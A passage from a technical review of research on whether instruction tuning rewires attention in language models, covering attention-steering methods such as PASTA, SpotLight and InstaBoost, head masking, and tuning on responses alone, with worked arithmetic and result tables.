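### Whether a new use of an old vector is rewiring

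If the claim is right, tuning trains a model to select its later pathway according to a vector it already had. Whether this is rewiring depends on which of the three axes one considers.

The list of important heads for each task might barely change even if tuning separates the tasks. For example, the base model might use the same ten later heads for antonyms and comparatives, while the tuned model uses heads 1 to 7 for antonyms and heads 4 to 10 for comparatives. The overlap between the tasks would fall from 1 to 0.4, a clear separation. But for each task, the overlap between the base and tuned models would be 0.7, which would count as gating under the rule that Pandere and colleagues used. *Patches of Nonlinearity* compares tasks within each model, so it doesn't provide the overlap between base and tuned models on the same task.

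The heads' roles could also stay the same. If tuning only makes the vector clearer, a later head given the same recorded input would still attend to the same tokens and write the same output. Sun and colleagues found weak recovery when they transplanted heads, which fits this possibility. If tuning instead changed a head's query or key weights so that it now responds to the vector, the head would behave differently on the same input, and a large enough difference would mean it had a new role.

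The case for rewiring is strongest for connections. If a later head did not depend on the instruction vector before tuning but does afterwards, tuning has added a connection. If the head already depended on the vector slightly, tuning has strengthened an existing connection, which is reweighting. The base model already partly separates the two tasks, which makes reweighting more plausible, at least for some heads.

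Evidence from whole circuits also suggests that tuning changes them only partly. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies how a number in a prompt pulls a model's estimate up or down, and compares the top 5% of connections in base and instruct models. The two versions share many of these connections. Judged by this overlap, tuning changed the ranking of connections slightly more than switching between high and low numbers did within a single model. The prompts test susceptibility to a number, so the result may not apply to choosing between instructed tasks.

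## Changing attention without tuning, and tuning without instructions

If tuning makes models follow instructions by raising attention to them, raising that attention directly should have a similar effect. Several groups of researchers have done so without changing the models' weights. Others have tuned base models on responses alone, so the training data contained no instructions for the heads to learn to attend to.

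### Three ways to raise attention by hand

All three methods for raising attention use the same arithmetic. Suppose the instruction's tokens together hold a share a of a head's attention. Multiplying their unnormalised weights (the exponentials of their scores) by M changes that share to

a′ = Ma / (Ma + 1 − a)

With M = 5, a share of 0.10 rises to 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36, and the share of everything else falls from 0.90 to 0.64. The methods differ in how they set M and which heads they change.

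*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, which changes only selected heads. It multiplies those heads' attention weights on all tokens outside the instruction by 0.01 and then rescales, equivalent to M = 100. To select the heads, the researchers steered one head at a time on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept the heads that ranked near the top on every task. In LLaMA 7B, this left between 25 and 86 of the 1,024 heads, depending on the cutoff.

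*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduces SpotLight, which works on all heads and sets a target share t of attention for the instruction. Where the instruction's share a is below t, SpotLight multiplies the instruction's weights by M = t/a, and elsewhere it changes nothing. The new share falls between t/(1 + t) and t, below the target, because raising the instruction's weights also raises the sum they are divided by.

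InstaBoost, the simplest of the three, adds the same bonus B to the score of every instruction token in all heads, so M = e^B everywhere. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) tuned M between 1 and 20.

| | PASTA | SpotLight | InstaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads changed | Selected | All | All |
| Multiplier M | 100 | t/a if a is below t | Constant |
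| A share of 0.02 becomes | 0.67 | 0.093 (t = 0.1) | 0.093 (M = 5) |
| A share of 0.10 becomes | 0.92 | 0.10 (t = 0.1) | 0.36 (M = 5) |
| Models in the original paper | Two base models | Seven instruct models | Two instruct models |

The size of these changes probably explains a conflict between the first two papers. Steering all heads with PASTA made LLaMA worse at producing a requested format than no steering, whereas SpotLight worked best when it steered all heads and often did harm when it steered a single layer. PASTA's multiplier leaves a head little attention for anything but the instruction, and a model can still work well when this happens in a few dozen heads but not in all of them. SpotLight usually has a target of 0.1, at which it never raises the instruction's share of attention above a tenth.

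### Steering base models

PASTA's results matter most for the comparison with tuning because LLaMA 7B and GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, had no instruction tuning. In two of the tasks, the prompt was a short biography followed by an instruction, and PASTA raised attention to the instruction. One instruction asked for the person's occupation in JSON, and the other asked the model to replace "she" and "he" with "they" and then give the occupation. The table gives the results as percentages.

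| Model | Measure | No steering | Heads selected on other tasks | Heads selected partly on this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Valid JSON | 60.0 | 88.2 | 96.6 |
| LLaMA 7B | Right occupation in the JSON | 54.9 | 49.1 | 85.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | Pronouns replaced | 71.8 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| GPT-J | Valid JSON | 28.8 | 46.7 | 91.5 |
| GPT-J | Right occupation in the JSON | 25.1 | 34.7 | 18.6 |
| GPT-J | Pronouns replaced | 39.9 | 91.6 | 93.0 |

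The middle column is the fairer test because the researchers chose those heads without using the task being tested. Both models still followed the instruction's form much more often. A base model can therefore get better at following instructions without any change to its weights.

Steering sometimes made the content of the answers less accurate. Without steering, 87% of GPT-J's valid JSON outputs contained the right occupation, but only 20% did when the steered heads were selected partly on this task. The occupation is in the biography, which receives less attention when the instruction receives more.

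These base models could also already do some of what the instructions asked. Rewording the JSON instruction raised GPT-J's rate of valid output from 28.8% to 63.3% without steering, a higher rate than PASTA achieved on the original wording with heads from other tasks. So steering may have much the same effect as a clearer prompt, and the experiments don't show that it could turn a base model into a general assistant. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) has since rerun PASTA on Qwen3 base models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The original search for heads took about two hours on these models, while a faster selection method took one or two minutes.

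Whether steering counts as reweighting depends on the head. If a head already gives the instruction 0.10 of its attention, M = 5 strengthens an existing pattern. But if a head gives the instruction only 0.01, PASTA raises that share to 0.50. If tuning had the same effect, researchers who recorded attention on prompts would take it as a sign of rewiring.

### Steering models that are already tuned

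SpotLight and InstaBoost test whether instruct models would benefit from still more attention to the instruction. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, SpotLight measured how often seven models followed every instruction in a prompt, and raised the average from 43% to 51%. Each model gained between 5 and 11 points. Before steering, Llama 3.1 70B scored only three points higher than the 8B version (45% and 42%), so something other than ability may have limited the scores. It could be the format of the prompts, which another model had rewritten to separate the instructions from the rest of the request.

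SpotLight also roughly halved the average drop in accuracy over five turns of conversation, from 18.2% to 9.3%. Repeating the instructions at every turn had a similar benefit, which suggests that distance from the instruction was part of the problem. SpotLight did not improve compliance with requests to be helpful or supportive. Venkateswaran and Contractor suggest that such compliance depends more on the model's underlying abilities.

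Guardieiro and colleagues compared all three methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table shows success rates in percent for four groups of tasks.

| Instruction | No instruction | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express a given emotion | 4.3 | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Answer as if seeking power or wealth | 16.0 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Answer factual questions correctly | 59.0 | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
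| Complete a text without toxicity | 5.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

Extra attention helped most with emotions. InstaBoost raised the success rate for expressing fear from 50% to 92%, while surprise was already at 100% with the instruction alone. On factual questions, InstaBoost made no difference, and the other two methods did slightly worse than the plain instruction. This makes sense, because attending more to the words "correct/factual answer" does not supply a fact that the model lacks. The differences on toxicity are within the margin of error.

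Results were also uneven in the second model, an instruct version of Gemma 7B. InstaBoost raised success from 38% to 84% when the model had to answer open questions as if seeking wealth, but success went from 36% to 34% when it had to answer as if seeking power.

The gains on emotions overstate how well the models followed the whole prompt, because a classifier judged only the emotion. When asked to name the world's longest river in a sad tone, the model given only the instruction named the Nile and lamented it. The printed part of InstaBoost's answer describes the river as a reminder of everything lost, but never names it. SpotLight's failures were more severe. With a target of 0.4, the model responded to a question about the definition of art by saying that it felt a deep sadness.

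Guardieiro and colleagues explain this trade-off with a simplified model in which attention chooses among rules. Suppose m rules from the instruction and k rules from the rest of the prompt apply at a given step, all with equal scores. To override the instruction after a boost, competing text must be stronger than before by a factor of

(mM + k) / (m + k)

With one instruction rule, nine others and M = 5, the factor is 14/10, or 1.4. But the boost also divides the weight of each of the nine other rules by 1.4, including any that the model needs to answer the question, so their combined weight falls from 0.90 to 0.64, as in the first example. The same reduction protects against competing text and weakens useful context, so no choice of M gives one effect without the other.

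### Switching heads off in place of an instruction

Steering still relies on an instruction in the prompt. In *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that switching off some attention heads made a model perform a particular task with no instruction and no change to its parameters. They call the set of heads needed for a task its functional pathway. Switching off heads outside the pathway could improve performance, much as base LLaMA tracked objects better with only the heads identified in a tuned model.

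*AHAMask* (2025) applies the same idea to language models that process audio. It trains a mask, with a 0 or a 1 for every head, on examples of one task without instructions. The masks performed at least as well as written instructions. These models have 3 to 15 billion parameters but only a few thousand heads, so a mask takes up less than a kilobyte. That is far too little to store the ability to transcribe speech, for example, so the ability must already be in the model and the mask only selects it.

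The mask multiplies each head's output by 0 or 1 and changes nothing else, so this is pure reweighting. It also shows that selecting heads can replace an instruction. However, the training examples supply the information that the instruction would have given, so the mask doesn't show how a model uses the word "translate" to select the right heads. Training might also find a combination of heads that never occurs in normal use.

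Translation would be a good case for studying what a mask selects. In *Disentangling meaning from language in LLM-based machine translation*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues divide translation into producing text in the target language and preserving the meaning of the input, and look for the heads responsible for each. If the two depend on different heads, masks for translating into French and German should differ mainly in the heads that set the output language.

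Researchers can also use gates between 0 and 1 instead of a strict mask. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) learns such gates for Llama 3 models and sorts heads into those that help with a task, those that interfere and those that make no difference. It also found that instruction following and learning from examples are separable, which agrees with the low overlap Davidson and colleagues found between instruction heads and demonstration heads.

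### Training on responses alone

A separate line of work asks whether models need to see instructions during tuning at all. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, used 1,030 pairs of instructions and responses to tune Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. They then tuned the same base models on the responses alone, with an empty string where the instruction had been. The loss becomes

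−log p(response | empty prompt)

Another language model judged which of two answers to a request was better, with a correction for length. Against the model tuned on instruction-response pairs, the models tuned on responses alone won about 43% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base models won 2.4% (Llama) and 4.7% (OLMo) of the time.

The training examples contained no instruction, so no error signal could train a head to attend to one. Training can still change attention to instructions as a side effect, because it adjusts the weights that produce queries at response positions. But the ability to connect a request with its answer must come almost entirely from pretraining.

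Hewitt and colleagues checked how often a model gives an instruction's own response a higher probability than the response to a different instruction. Guessing would give 50%. Base Llama was right 80.4% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 77.4%, while the two OLMo models scored 74.5% and 74.3%. Base models already match responses to instructions as well as tuned ones do, but they give an even higher probability to text that isn't a response, such as another request.

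Two simpler explanations failed. Some responses begin by repeating the request, which could have revealed the missing instructions, but removing these openings left OLMo's win rate at 43.3%. Replacing the words "user" and "assistant" in the chat template with the letters A and B lowered Llama's win rate only to 41.8%.

### Training on one narrow task

Perhaps models only need to learn what a good response looks like. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues tuned the two base models on data whose responses would be bad answers to most requests. The table gives win rates in percent against the model tuned on general instructions.

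| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Python code from short descriptions | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems from titles | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes from names of dishes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games from players' ratings | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Every dataset except chess produced a model that could answer general requests. A model tuned only on poems could explain in prose how US states got their names. The model tuned on mathematics wrote in the style of its training data when a request resembled a mathematics problem. It answered most other requests normally, but often ended with the four hash signs and a number that close every solution in that dataset.

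The chess models responded to almost everything with chess games. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because nearly all games open with one of a few moves, which makes the opening very easy to learn. It may also be because the chess prompts contain only two ratings and no request in words. The poetry prompts consist of "Write a poem called" and then the title, so poetry tuning includes an instruction, though always the same one. Of the two experiments, response tuning is therefore the better evidence that models don't need instructions in training.

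### Three rules that never read the instruction

The last experiment involves no training. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules by hand that adjust the base model's probability for each next word:

1. The longer the response, the more likely the end of the text becomes.
2. Fifteen words and symbols become more or less likely throughout. For instance, the rules suppress the angle bracket that starts a template marker, and the word "I", with which base models often begin a refusal.
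3. Words that the response already contains become less likely.

The adjusted probability of word w after text x is

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, the base model gives an angle bracket a probability of 0.6, "Tiramisu" 0.2 and all other words 0.2. If the rules multiply the bracket's probability by 0.05 and leave the rest unchanged, the three values become 0.03, 0.2 and 0.2. After division by their sum, "Tiramisu" has a probability of about 0.47 and the response can begin.

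With all three rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version, about as many as the best model tuned on a single task. Without the first rule it won 10.4%, without the second 16.3%, and without the third 14.3%.

The rules depend on the response so far but not on the instruction, so everything specific to the request comes from the base model. For any given text, every head also attends exactly as it does in the base model. Some instruction following is therefore possible without a shift in attention toward the instruction. This agrees with an earlier finding, cited by Hewitt and colleagues, that a base model would have chosen 77.7% of the tokens in desirable responses.

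All these win rates were measured against a weak opponent, a model with seven billion parameters tuned on about a thousand examples. The judge compared the general quality of answers, so a model could do fairly well and still miss exact requirements such as a word count. Pretraining data may also contain instructions with responses. OLMo's developers did not deliberately add any, but there is no such assurance for Llama 2.

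### Whether ordinary tuning takes any of these routes

Steering attention or masking heads can be enough to make a model follow an instruction better or do a task without one. Response tuning shows that a model can learn to answer requests without seeing pairs of instructions and responses. But boosting attention, switching off heads and adjusting output probabilities are very different changes, and all of them work to some extent. The success of any one is therefore only weak evidence that ordinary instruction tuning uses it, or that tuning just adjusts what is already in the model.

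Training on instruction-response pairs beats training on responses alone by about 57 to 43, but the experiments don't show whether the difference lies in attention. Sun and colleagues found that important heads attended more to the instruction after tuning, but restoring the tuned weights of shallow neurons recovered more of the behaviour than restoring those of heads.

Researchers could help settle this by using the steering methods to lower attention to the instruction instead of raising it. Suppose a head gives the instruction 0.10 of its attention in the base model and 0.36 in the instruct model. Setting M to 1/5 in the instruct model would bring the share back to about 0.10 without changing any weights. If the model then followed instructions much less well, and an equal cut in attention to other tokens did less harm, the extra attention would be part of how tuning works. If the model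 followed instructions as well as before, the rise would be a by-product. Measuring attention in a model tuned only on responses would also help, because a similar rise there could not have come from practice at reading instructions.
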